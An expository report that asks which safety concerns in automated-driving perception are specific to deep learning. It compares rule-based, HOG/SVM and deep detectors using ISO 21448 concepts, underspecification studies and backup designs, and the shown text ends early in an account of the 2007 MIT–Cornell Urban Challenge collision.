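# Which safety concerns in automated-driving perception are specific to deep learning

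## Classical and deep perception, and what would make a concern specific to deep learning

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns raw sensor data into a description of the road, such as where the lane runs, which signs apply and who is about to step off the kerb. The data come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Before deep learning, engineers built perception mostly from hand-written rules and small trained classifiers. Developers now rely heavily on deep neural networks, many-layered models that learn their own features from the raw data. Safety engineers have listed what can go wrong with these networks, but the lists rarely compare them with the older methods. Someone who reads that a deep network is brittle, or that it depends on the quality of its labels, cannot tell whether the detector it replaced was any better.

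### One camera image, three detectors

Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb twenty metres ahead of a car, and the car's camera records one frame.

In rule-based perception, people write the decision logic and thresholds by hand. *Shape-based Pedestrian Detection* (Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues, 2000) describes such a detector for ARGO, an experimental self-steering car in Italy. The program shrinks the frame to 256 by 288 pixels, keeps a central region and maps vertical and horizontal edges separately with a Sobel operator, a small fixed filter that measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. It compares images from the car's two cameras to delete edges that belong to the distant background. It then scores image columns for how symmetrical the vertical edges are on either side, on the assumption that people are upright and roughly symmetrical. Cars are symmetrical too,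 but they have many horizontal edges, so the program subtracts a score for those. The best columns become candidates, and the program draws a box around each one, locating the top by matching a fixed silhouette of a head and shoulders at three sizes. It discards boxes whose height, width or proportions fall outside set limits, or whose contents are too uniform.

A person wrote every one of those steps. Broggi and colleagues set the weights of the edge maps and the size limits by experiment, and they based the silhouette on features common to many sample human shapes. The engineers therefore used examples to shape the program, but the paper describes no training algorithm for the detector. The method needed the whole pedestrian in the picture, at a distance of 10 to 40 metres, so it would cover the person at twenty metres but probably not a person half hidden by a parked van.

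A shallow learned detector uses hand-designed image features and leaves the decision to a simple trained classifier. The best-known example, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005, combines histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the edge directions in each small patch of an image, with a linear support vector machine (SVM). The detector slides a window of 64 by 128 pixels across the frame at several scales. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and tallies the strength of the edges in each of nine directions for each cell. It then rescales the tallies over overlapping blocks of two by two cells, which makes them less sensitive to shadow and dim light. Each window has 7 × 15 blocks with 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers in all. People designed all of these steps, and training does not change them.

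Training enters with the SVM, or support vector machine. If *x* is the list of 3,780 numbers, the classifier computes a score

*f(x) = w · x + b*

and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds a threshold. The vector *w* holds one weight for each number in *x*, and *b* is a constant. A training algorithm chooses both from windows that people have labelled as containing a pedestrian or not. It looks for the values that separate the two groups with the widest possible margin, with a penalty for each example that ends up too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

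Production cars used the same division of labour. Grimm (2013), then the engineer responsible for lane keeping at Mercedes-Benz, writes in *Camera-based driver assistance systems* that engineers pick features for each function: measurements of lane-marking boundaries, circular shapes that might be traffic signs, and shape or appearance characteristics for pedestrians. A classifier, usually trained on a very large number of samples, then decides whether the object is there. A tracker follows the decisions over time because recognition from single frames would be too unstable to use.

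A deep network starts from the pixels. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, a group at the car supplier Bosch, describe it as a stack of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, processes them, applies an activation function (typically a simple non-linear step) and passes the result on. The last layer gives a probability *p(y | x)* for each possible answer *y*, for instance that a certain region of the image *x* shows a pedestrian. To train the network, developers collect images *x<sub>i</sub>* with labels *y<sub>i</sub>* and adjust the network's weights *θ* in many small steps so as to reduce the loss

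*L(θ) = − Σ log p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)*,

which grows whenever the network gives the correct label a low probability. People choose the layers, the loss and the data, and they usually write the labels. Training produces the rest, including the features. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, also from Bosch, add that people can neither formally analyse nor interpret most of the features that result.

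Engineers often call both rule-based and shallow learned detectors "classical", but the two differ in a way that matters here. The HOG detector already depends on labelled examples, whereas the ARGO program depends on them at most through the judgement of the people who tuned it.

### From a concern to a missed stop sign

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), provides the vocabulary for tracing a perception error to an accident. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in a component that works as built, either a gap in its specification or a limit in its technical capability. A *triggering condition* is a specific circumstance on the road that activates the weakness. The component then produces a wrong output, known as an *output insufficiency*. Alone or together with other wrong outputs, this output can contribute to hazardous vehicle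 behaviour, which causes a hazard, a potential source of harm.

Abrecht and colleagues add a *safety concern* to the start of the chain, as the source of the functional insufficiency. The term is Bosch's own addition to the standard's vocabulary. In their example, the safety concern is that the training data contains nothing similar to a certain road sign that requires drivers to stop. As a result, the network may fail to recognise such signs, which is the functional insufficiency. The triggering condition arises when the car comes to an intersection with one. The network reports no stop sign, and the car drives through. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car stops anyway and the chain is broken.

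They have another stop-sign example with the same ending and a different beginning. Here the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a network, and the concern is brittleness. More photographs of unusual stop signs would help in the case of the unfamiliar sign and probably do little against the patch. That is their reason for listing sources of error and not just errors. (The patch sits a little awkwardly in this framework, because ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448. An attacker's sticker belongs formally to a different standard, while the same network's sensitivity to rain or sensor noise stays inside this one.)

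No step in the chain requires a deep network. ISO's example of a specification gap is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits that sign. A sign reader built from hand-written rules would fail in the same way.

Another ISO standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, whether from random hardware failures or systematic faults such as software bugs. It assumes that the intended function is safe, so ISO 21448 covers the case where a detector runs exactly as built and still misses a pedestrian.

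### Nine concerns, then fourteen

Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns in 2020. In 2024 Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier list, revised it to fourteen concerns in four categories. They kept six of the original concerns unchanged, extended three (one of which became four) and added two. In the table, "operational design domain" means the conditions, such as roads, weather and times of day, in which a driving system is designed to work.

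| Category (2024) | Concern (2024) | What it means | Concern in the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the operational design domain | Nobody can describe in full detail what the car will meet | Data distribution is a poor approximation of the real world |
| | Insufficient coverage of the open-world domain | The collected data miss parts of it, above all rare events | Same as above |
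| | Distributional shift over time | Seasons, ageing sensors and new kinds of vehicle change the input | Distributional shift over time |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Test data overlap with training data, or developers reuse the test set, so results look too good | Inadequate separation of test and training data |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | Wrong labels cause errors in the detector and in its test results | Dependence on labelling quality |
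| | Susceptibility to data biases | Too few examples of some groups, such as wheelchair users, skew the behaviour | Data distribution is a poor approximation of the real world |
| | Domain mismatch | The data come from other cameras, regions or simulations than those of actual use | Same as above |
| Characteristics of deep networks | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | Choices of data, loss and architecture have side effects | None |
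| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Confidence scores are an unreliable guide to whether an output is right | Unreliable confidence information |
| | Brittleness | Changes that leave the meaning of the scene intact change the output | Brittleness |
| | Incomprehensibility | People cannot follow how the network arrives at an output | Incomprehensible behaviour |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What engineers want, what they write down and what the component does differ | None |
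| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Average scores weigh a harmless miss like a dangerous one | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Tests contain too few rare situations to show what happens in them | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |

Abrecht and colleagues write that two of the four categories, open-world context and the category of analysis and evaluation, are concerns for any component of an automated driving system, while the other two are "deep learning-specific categories". If so, eight of the fourteen concerns came in with deep learning, and the other six predate it or would arise with any technique. They make this claim in one sentence and don't support it with a comparison to an older detector. That is understandable, since the categories were meant to help different engineering teams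 divide the work.

Willers and colleagues are more cautious in their 2020 paper, where they note in a footnote that a large share of their concerns may also apply to machine-learning methods other than the deep networks they focus on. The two statements are especially hard to reconcile for the data category. A linear SVM learns from labelled windows, so somebody has to label them properly and keep the test windows separate. Grimm's account of production practice in 2013 already includes expert labelling of recorded video and separate data for verifying a trained classifier before release.

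The classification also looks uncertain for concerns considered common to any component. Abrecht and colleagues include misalignment among these, yet they explain it by contrasting rule-based algorithms, which engineers implement explicitly, with deep networks, whose functions are created implicitly through training. The broadest of the old concerns, that data approximate the real world poorly, has two successors in the open-world category and two in the data category, which fall on opposite sides of the proposed border.

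Part of the trouble, I think it is fair to say of this literature, is an unstated comparator.

When Abrecht and colleagues contrast deep networks with older methods, they compare them with rule-based algorithms or hand-crafted feature extractors. Dependence on labels looks new compared with the ARGO program, but not compared with the HOG detector.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) note in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that the field has no common taxonomy, and they use five limitations: lack of generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They also separate limitations that come from a network's nature, such as its lack of causal reasoning, from those that come from its nurture, such as biased data or poor labelling. Better data or training can often fix the nurture limitations. Most of Bosch's data category would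 count as nurture, which fits badly with calling it specific to deep networks. But Pavlitska and colleagues don't compare deep networks with older detectors either, and the definition they adopt already describes an insufficiency as inherent to deep-network technology.

### What would count as specific

A concern can be specific to deep learning in a strong or a weak sense, so this report uses three labels. A concern is *new in kind* if classical perception did not have it at all. It is *different in degree* if classical and deep detectors both have it, but to a measurably different extent. It is *remedy lost* if it is an old concern whose established engineering remedy no longer works on a deep network. A concern that fits none of these labels is an old one that is not specific to deep learning. Willers and colleagues give a possible example of *remedy lost* when they write that incomprehensible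 behaviour impedes fault tree analysis, a standard method for tracing a failure back to its possible causes.

Labelling a concern requires checking for it in both older kinds of detector. If it is absent from hand-written rules but present in an SVM, it came from learning from examples rather than from depth, although depth may still have made it worse or harder to treat.

The labels are hard to apply mainly because engineers give deep networks harder tasks. The ARGO program had to find whole, upright pedestrians within 40 metres. The 2024 list concerns networks that locate and classify many kinds of object, or label every pixel, in open traffic. Willers and colleagues note that developers turn to deep learning because nobody can specify the varied appearance of pedestrians well enough for a rule-based algorithm to recognise them every time. Some concerns may therefore come from the task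 rather than from deep learning. A safety analysis from 2012 already dealt with insufficient models used for an airbag and a video-based emergency brake.

A case that seems to favour the older technique shows how the confusion arises. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, derived strict bounds for Depth Clustering, a rule-based lidar algorithm that separates the ground from obstacles by geometry. They illustrate the idea with a simple condition: the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

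*y ≥ ax + b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar. Suppose a safety standard requires the car to detect everything at least 10 centimetres high. With *a* positive, the condition gives the greatest distance at which detection is certain, *x = (0.10 − b)/a* in metres. The car's braking ability then gives the highest speed at which it can still stop in time. Bansal and colleagues write that nobody has yet achieved such an analysis for perception based on neural networks.

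To achieve this, however, they narrow the task. Their algorithm must determine an obstacle's distance, within a bounded error, and which line on the road the car must not cross. It does not have to identify the obstacle. They argue that avoiding a collision does not require this, which seems right, but the algorithm then does not distinguish a stop sign from any other post. The bounded algorithm therefore differs from an unbounded network in both technique and task.

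Some of the contrast would probably survive a fairer test. Bansal and colleagues point out that verifying even simple properties of a deep network is NP-complete, which in practice means that known methods can take unmanageably long as networks grow, and that existing verifications cover only small sets of inputs. How much of the contrast would survive is unknown without a network that does the same reduced job. A fair comparison would give each detector the same inputs, require the same outputs and score them the same way. It would also have to account for starting accuracy, because a detector that already misses half the pedestrians in clear weather has fewer detections to lose in the rain, so a small drop does not show that it is robust.

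The answer matters for vehicle design because a common proposal is to keep a classical detector on board as a backup. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a design. A mission layer with deep networks handles the driving, while a safety layer runs the bounded lidar algorithm to check whether the networks have missed an obstacle. If a miss could lead to a collision, the safety layer starts a corrective action. The design does not help with the missed stop sign, because the safety layer does not read signs.

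The value of a second channel for detecting obstacles depends on what it has in common with the first. Bansal and colleagues note that copying a component gives no protection against faults that all the copies share, such as an error in the algorithm, so engineers combine different algorithms or inputs. The same reasoning applies to safety concerns. If a deep network misses a pedestrian because of an odd pattern on a coat, a detector that only measures geometry may well still register the person. But both may miss a kind of obstacle that neither team anticipated.

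Under ISO's definitions, a single-point functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour on its own, while a multiple-point insufficiency does so only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. Adding a backup channel can turn a single-point insufficiency into a multiple-point one. However, the same triggering condition may activate the weaknesses in both channels at once, in which case the backup adds little.

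The design of a backup also depends on which error it is meant to prevent. Grimm describes a lane departure system at Mercedes-Benz that ran two different lane-detection algorithms and braked only when they agreed, to avoid braking for no reason. Perception Simplex is meant to guard against missed detections, so its safety layer has to be able to act when the deep network reports nothing.

Bansal and colleagues tested their design in simulation by deliberately making the obstacle detection fail and observing how the vehicle responded. This is a sensible way to check that the safety layer reacts when only the network has failed. However, it doesn't estimate how often the network and the lidar algorithm would miss the same obstacle on a real road. That rate depends on which safety concerns the two share.

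## Incomplete specification: an airbag and a radar-based emergency brake, 2012

A deep network and its classical backup will probably fail together if the task description contains a mistake, because the teams that built them both worked from it. The 2024 Bosch list begins with a concern of this kind, that nobody can fully describe what a car will meet on the road. Engineers at Bosch and at TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, analysed the problem in 2012, before deep networks reached series-production cars, and their main example involves no learning.

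### The airbag and the pothole

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) describes an airbag case from a June 2009 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. An airbag has to open in an accident and stay closed otherwise. No sensor directly measures whether an accident is happening, so engineers use a measurable substitute, usually an acceleration that exceeds a threshold in a certain direction. In the court case, a pothole produced the same acceleration and the airbag fired, which, according to the paper, led to an accident. The airbag fired because the software followed its specification, not because of a programming error.

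Let *h(x)* be the acceleration that the sensor measures in situation *x*, and let *g* be the program that decides whether to fire. If

*h(crash) = h(pothole)*, then *g(h(crash)) = g(h(pothole))*

for every possible program *g*. Better code cannot help, since the two situations have become identical before the code runs. The flaw is in the choice of *h*.

An assumption like *h* is called a *deductive model* in the 2012 paper. Engineers use it to get from one description of a system to a more detailed one, in this case from "accident" to "acceleration above the threshold". Even the safety goals contain such a model, because they assume that an open airbag protects the occupants, and in some accidents a closed one would protect them better. Under ISO 26262, published the year before, engineers were to verify that each description follows from the one above it, but the standard had no method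 for checking whether the deductive model was any good.

### Oversimplified and underspecified models

The acceleration threshold is an *oversimplified* model. It gives an answer for every input, but it lumps together some situations that need different answers. Engineers have the whole model in front of them before they build anything, so they can estimate in advance where it will go wrong. For an airbag, the trouble lies in a narrow band of accelerations that both crashes and harmless jolts can produce. Designers put the threshold somewhere in that band, and the remaining ambiguity rarely matters in practice. (It did matter in the court case, and with a model that passed for mature.)

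Recognising objects requires what Spanfelner and colleagues call an *underspecified* model. Nobody can describe every object that might appear on a road, so engineers choose some distinguishing factors, collect samples and generalise from them. Every object has a correct answer, but engineers know it only for the samples. Even thousands of hours of recorded driving contain only a small part of what can happen.

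Engineers complete such a model by choosing a family of functions with adjustable parameters and tuning these until the system performs well in tests. The paper shows how this can mislead, using a set of points that a straight line fits closely although the true relation is a sine curve. No slope or intercept turns the line into a sine, and the good fit to the samples doesn't reveal the error. Since the model is created only during development, nobody can judge its errors beforehand, even in theory.

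Spanfelner and colleagues list machine learning as one way to tune parameters, alongside manual adjustment and, elsewhere, planned series of experiments. Parts of a hand-written perception program can therefore be incompletely specified, just as a trained classifier is. For example, the developers of the ARGO pedestrian detector set its edge weights and size limits by experiment.

### Where the V-model breaks

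ISO 26262 uses the V-model as its reference process. On the left arm of the V, engineers turn safety goals into system requirements, then software requirements, then an architecture, modules and code. On the right arm, they test each level against the matching specification on the left, from single modules to the finished system. If every step down the left arm is a refinement, meaning that it adds detail without contradicting anything above it, correct modules form a system that meets its safety goals.

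An underspecified model removes a step from the left arm of the V-model, because nobody derives a software requirement such as "react to this pattern" from a safety goal such as "do not brake without an obstacle". The safety goal is specific to the application, but the software requirements are generic. They describe a family of functions and a tuning procedure that might also be used to sort parcels. The software becomes a braking system only through tuning, which comes after much of the code exists. The samples used for tuning have to replace the missing specification, but they specify behaviour only for the cases they contain.

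The incomplete specification weakens testing, the right arm of the V-model. Module and integration tests can show that the code implements the generic functions correctly (the paper's example is testing a neural network neuron by neuron), but they give no evidence that the system meets the safety goal. A system that handles every sample correctly meets this partial specification but may still brake for a drain cover.

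According to the 2012 analysis, stepwise refinement, an established remedy, already failed for any recogniser that engineers complete from samples, whether an algorithm or a person sets its parameters. The label *remedy lost* therefore does not fit this concern, even though stepwise refinement does not work on a deep network either.

### A brake that has to recognise pedestrians

The paper's worked example is an emergency brake that uses only radar and reacts only to other vehicles. It should brake if and only if a collision is unavoidable. The program identifies a vehicle by a certain set of radar reflections, and engineers can establish that link only from a sample, so the model is underspecified. It is also oversimplified, because a drinks can or a drain cover may reflect similarly, particularly if the radar cannot measure height. A better sensor would resolve these two cases but not the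 general problem. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of the dummy cars that developers use on test tracks, which look like real cars to the sensor although hitting one does no damage.

The brake also has to predict crashes. Using physics alone, it could tell that a crash was unavoidable only a few hundred milliseconds beforehand, which is too late to be of much use. Engineers therefore add assumptions about reaction times, tyres and the behaviour of other drivers, and some of these assumptions will sometimes be false.

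A separate example is a video-based driver assistance system, in which a falsely detected object can violate the safety goal. Tuning such a system to detect more real obstacles also makes it brake more often when there is no obstacle.

An emergency brake that responds to pedestrians needs a model that links the word "pedestrian" to patterns in an image. The ARGO program's model, which is mostly oversimplified, treats a pedestrian as something upright, roughly symmetrical and within certain proportions. An engineer can read these conditions and suspect, before any test drive, that a man bending over a pushchair will not meet them. Developers don't always check their rules this way, and some have written rules that left out a whole type of road user.

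The HOG detector uses an oversimplified description of each window and an underspecified scoring rule. The description reduces each window to 3,780 numbers, and any two windows with the same numbers get the same score, just as the crash and the pothole did. People designed this fixed description, so they can study in advance what it discards. The weights that turn the numbers into a score are learned from labelled windows, and nobody could have judged them before training.

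In a deep network, training produces both the features and the classifier. The network also treats some situations that look different as the same, but nobody chose which ones, and there is no fixed description to study beforehand. This difference comes from learning the features, since the SVM also learns from examples. It affects how easily engineers can find an oversimplification, but all three detectors lack a complete definition of a pedestrian.

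### Equally accurate predictors that behave differently

Abrecht and colleagues see a further gap in deep networks, where engineers can specify the data, loss and architecture without fully specifying the resulting behaviour. Two networks can reach equally low loss yet have completely different hidden weaknesses.

The evidence they cite is a Google paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It uses the term from 2012 in a narrower sense, calling a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. Held-out tests can't distinguish between these predictors, so which one the procedure returns depends on some arbitrary detail of the training.

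Nothing in this definition requires depth, and the paper starts with three simple models. One is a textbook model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate

*β − 1/D*,

so early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, *β* = 0.5 with *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 10 both give 0.3 a day. Yet the first pair leads to a peak at which about 23% of the population has the disease, and the second to about 40%. People wrote these equations by hand and fitted only the two numbers, much as engineers do in rule-based perception.

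The second model has a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, followed by a trained linear step. The HOG detector also applies a trained linear step to fixed features, but its features are designed rather than random. D'Amour and colleagues found that, among predictors with indistinguishable test error, a small, deliberately chosen shift in the inputs could triple the error of one and leave that of another almost unchanged.

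The third model is linear and uses real data. Many genetic variants occur together, so researchers who predict a trait from genes usually pick one variant to represent each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they used. The predictors did about equally well on British participants in a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on other participants. Their rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135). HOG features are also strongly correlated, because neighbouring blocks overlap. A shallow pedestrian detector that uses them could well have the same problem, though the paper doesn't test one.

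The paper then tests two groups of deep networks. The first group is fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differ only in the random seed used in training. The second is thirty copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection, that differ only in the random details of their final training stage. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The four corruptions are at their highest intensity, and ObjectNet contains photos of everyday objects in unusual settings.

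| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on standard images, but the spread in accuracy was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. Accuracy on standard images hardly helped to predict which copies would do best on corrupted ones. If a carmaker retrains a network with a new seed, the network may therefore behave differently in bad conditions without the usual test revealing the change.

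Two copies of ResNet-50 may differ by a few percentage points on pixelated images, but the average copy loses 56 points. Most of the loss is common to all copies, so underspecification in this sense explains only a small part of it.

The random seed seems to be a new source of variation. For given windows and a given penalty, a linear SVM has a single best *w*, so repeating the training returns the same weights. A person made its arbitrary choices, such as the cell size or the selection of windows without pedestrians, and could write them down. Labelling the concern *different in degree* would require measuring whether deep detectors vary more than shallow ones on the same pedestrians. D'Amour and colleagues measured photo classifiers, medical models and language models, but no older vision method for comparison.

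### The open road as the source

Poddey, Brade and colleagues, also at Bosch, instead place the source outside the software. Their paper *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) calls a public road an *open context* because it has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, and new ones keep appearing. A developer has to work from simplified accounts of the system's purpose, its surroundings and the system itself. None of these can be complete, and each depends on the others. For example, metal structures beside the road matter if the car uses radar, while heat radiation matters only if a sensor responds to it.

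Every step from one account to the next rests on assumptions. If one of them is false, the car may match its specification perfectly and still be unsafe. Poddey and colleagues say in a footnote that a model derived from observations leaves a gap comparable to one that engineers derive by reasoning. On this view the person who writes rules and the person who trains a network have the same problem. (Wolfgang Branz of Bosch is an author of both this paper and the one from 2012, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

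They also explain why testing may not reveal the gap. Engineers tend to derive their tests from the same assumptions as their design. If a team never thought of a situation, it will neither handle it nor test for it, and the good test results will then seem to confirm the design. This applies to hand-written programs as much as to networks.

Other authors call the discrepancy between the intended and the specified function a *semantic gap*. *Safe AI* (2022) gives three causes for it: an unpredictable operating environment, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer to machines of decisions that would otherwise need human intuition or ethical judgement. The first is the open world again. The second could arise from the algorithm, and a deep network is an obvious candidate. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) also names the open context and the use of artificial intelligence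 as origins of uncertainty.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), written for safety engineers, gives an example of turning the requirement to identify pedestrians into one that engineers can measure. The box drawn around a pedestrian should be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. But engineers can only measure this once somebody has decided what counts as a pedestrian and where the person ends, so the original difficulty remains.

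There is a good argument that deep learning makes incomplete specification more common, even if it did not create the difficulty. Like Willers and colleagues, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that engineers use machine learning because rules only partly capture a category such as "pedestrian". Abrecht and colleagues even call it "a virtue" of deep networks that they need no explicit specification. If learning is what lets engineers attempt tasks that nobody can specify, cars with deep networks will have more unspecified functions than cars without them.

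That seems right as a description of what gets built, but engineers faced this problem before deep learning. Spanfelner and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of older system. Anti-lock brakes and stability control depend on the car's own motion, for which physical models are complete enough to yield a full technical specification. Systems that react to other road users have no such models. Weitzel, Winner and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung* (approval strategies for driver assistance systems that perceive their surroundings), written for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. They found that such systems may react wrongly in situations their developers never considered, and that existing methods could not show objectively that a list of situations was complete.

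The lidar algorithm that Bansal and colleagues analysed has to find anything at least 10 centimetres high, a specification precise enough for a proof. If a deep network did the same job, the specification would be just as precise, but engineers would still have no proof that the network meets it. Finding pedestrians has no complete specification, even when a rule-based program does it. The missing specification therefore comes from the task, and it is an old concern that fits none of the three labels. The missing proof is a separate concern that does depend on the technique.

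### Rare cases and a changing world

Abrecht and colleagues' main concern about insufficient coverage, or gaps in the collected data, is heavy-tailed distributions, where the probability of unusual events falls off so slowly that developers cannot neglect them.

Hand-written systems need coverage too, if only because someone has to think of the cases. Weitzel and colleagues describe how researchers designed a dummy target for testing radar systems. The researchers measured the reflections of cars of several classes from different directions, and used these measurements to derive a representative value for a car. This involves no learning, but as with any sample, it raises the question of how well the value represents vehicles that nobody measured.

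A detector that learns from examples, however, may be less accurate on classes that appear rarely in its data. A purely geometric rule has no such dependence on frequency, because it does not distinguish a wheelchair user from a walking pedestrian and treats both the same as long as they stand out from the road surface. The dependence comes from learning from samples, so it also affects the HOG detector and is hard to call a new kind of problem introduced by deep networks.

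Traffic also changes over time. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw. Many data sets contain none, and a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The car would then have to respond to an apparent pedestrian moving at 20 kilometres an hour. A hand-written tracker that assumes pedestrians move at walking speed would have the same problem.

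Poddey and colleagues treat change as a property of the open context and conclude that validation must continue after the car goes on sale. They want developers to write down their assumptions and build in *assumption monitors*, which indicate when one of them no longer holds. This is easier for the lidar algorithm than for a network, because the algorithm's guarantee depends on two sensor constants, *a* and *b*. If the sensor ages, the guarantee may no longer hold, but engineers know to measure both constants again. A network has no comparable short list of values to check, so its developers would have to repeat much of the testing.

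The component may also change. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists from the car industry and research between March and June 2025. They describe a *semantic drift* in which the written requirements no longer match what the perception system does, because teams retrain the system and change its algorithms faster than they update the documents or repeat the checks. Interviews can't show how common this is, and the study doesn't compare these systems with older ones. Some of the causes it lists, such as new sensors and test rules that vary by country, would also affect a rule-based system. Retraining would not affect a rule-based system, but it would affect an SVM.

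### What engineers do without a complete specification

In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues proposed replacing proof with statistics. For a video-based system, engineers would identify the factors that disturb object recognition and test them in planned combinations, omitting very rare ones. They would combine the resulting rate of false detections with statistical models of the rest of the system to estimate how often the car will violate the safety goal, then compare that estimate with a rate they have agreed to accept. They would continue collecting statistics after release. Spanfelner and colleagues concede that this method is not a rigorous proof.

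Recent work follows much the same lines and has more automation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) still finds no standardised conditions for specifying what an automated driving system should do, so developers keep adjusting the specification as they go. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, turn that habit into a method. They call a complete specification in advance unrealistic and start from the relation

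*D, S ⊨ R*,

which says that if the assumptions *D* about the surroundings hold, a system that behaves according to *S* will satisfy the requirements *R*. A failure is then a counterexample, a situation that the assumptions allow but in which the system violates a requirement.

Bennaceur and colleagues tested an automatic brake that combines a trained pedestrian detector with a conventional brake controller. A search program generated scenarios in a driving simulator by varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and walking direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with poor weather. Engineers can respond to such a failure by improving the system, restating the requirement or narrowing the assumptions. For extreme fog, Bennaceur and colleagues recommend looking at the assumptions, because the developers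 had never specified how much fog the brake had to handle. The researchers do not claim to find every failure, because the search covers only the factors programmed into it.

ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also does not rely on a complete description of behaviour. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at the chip company Qualcomm, reports that the specification recommends deriving safety requirements from several sources, including the functions the system should perform, a definition of its input space, desired properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Developers link each requirement to requirements on the data set, in both directions. They also monitor the system in use, and a modified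 system needs new approval before it returns to the road.

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a perception module that decides whether the car is inside its operational design domain, in this case a motorway, before it offers the driver hands-off steering. In their example, the module must be right at least 99% of the time in normal conditions, by day and night. It must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by up to 5 metres, the camera image is noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the system must start handing control back to the driver within 100 milliseconds. These requirements limit how often the module may be wrong but don't define what a motorway looks like.

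Engineers can remove a condition such as extreme fog from the specification by putting it outside the operational design domain, but the car then has to detect when it has left that domain. In the Qualcomm example, a trained perception module has to do this.

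## Hand-written perception rules in two collisions, 2007 and 2018

After collisions in 2007 and 2018, investigators traced a car's misjudgement of another road user to particular decisions in its software. No trained model appears in the account of the steps that led to the first collision. A trained classifier may have contributed to the second, but several of the errors came from rules that people had chosen.

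### Two driverless cars at an intersection, 2007

On 3 November 2007, eleven full-size driverless cars shared a closed course in Victorville, California, with human-driven cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. About four and a half hours into the race, Talos, a Land Rover from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to pass Skynet, a Chevrolet from Cornell University. They collided at about walking speed, and both went on to finish. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), written by members of both teams, reconstructs the crash from both cars' logs.

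Talos's software had no category for vehicles. Fifteen times a second, it grouped lidar returns into clusters, matched each cluster with one from the previous scan and estimated its velocity. An object that seemed to move faster than 3.0 metres per second became a moving "track", and Talos stayed out of a zone projected ahead of the track. The software treated anything slower as a "static obstacle" with a position and a size, and did not predict where it would go.

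The threshold was high because a moving lidar gives misleading velocities. As the car drives along a wall, different parts of the wall come into view, and the visible part seems to travel. Seen through a narrow gap, a patch of wall could look just like an approaching car. In effect, the software measured

*measured velocity = true velocity + apparent velocity*,

where the last term comes from sensor noise and the changing viewpoint. A high threshold removes most of the false motion, but it also removes real motion that is slow.

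Skynet was moving at 1.5 metres per second, below Talos's threshold for a moving object, so Talos treated it as a static obstacle and planned a path close around it. Talos then turned right to line up with its exit lane while Skynet rolled forward into the same space. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that Talos would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than the threshold.

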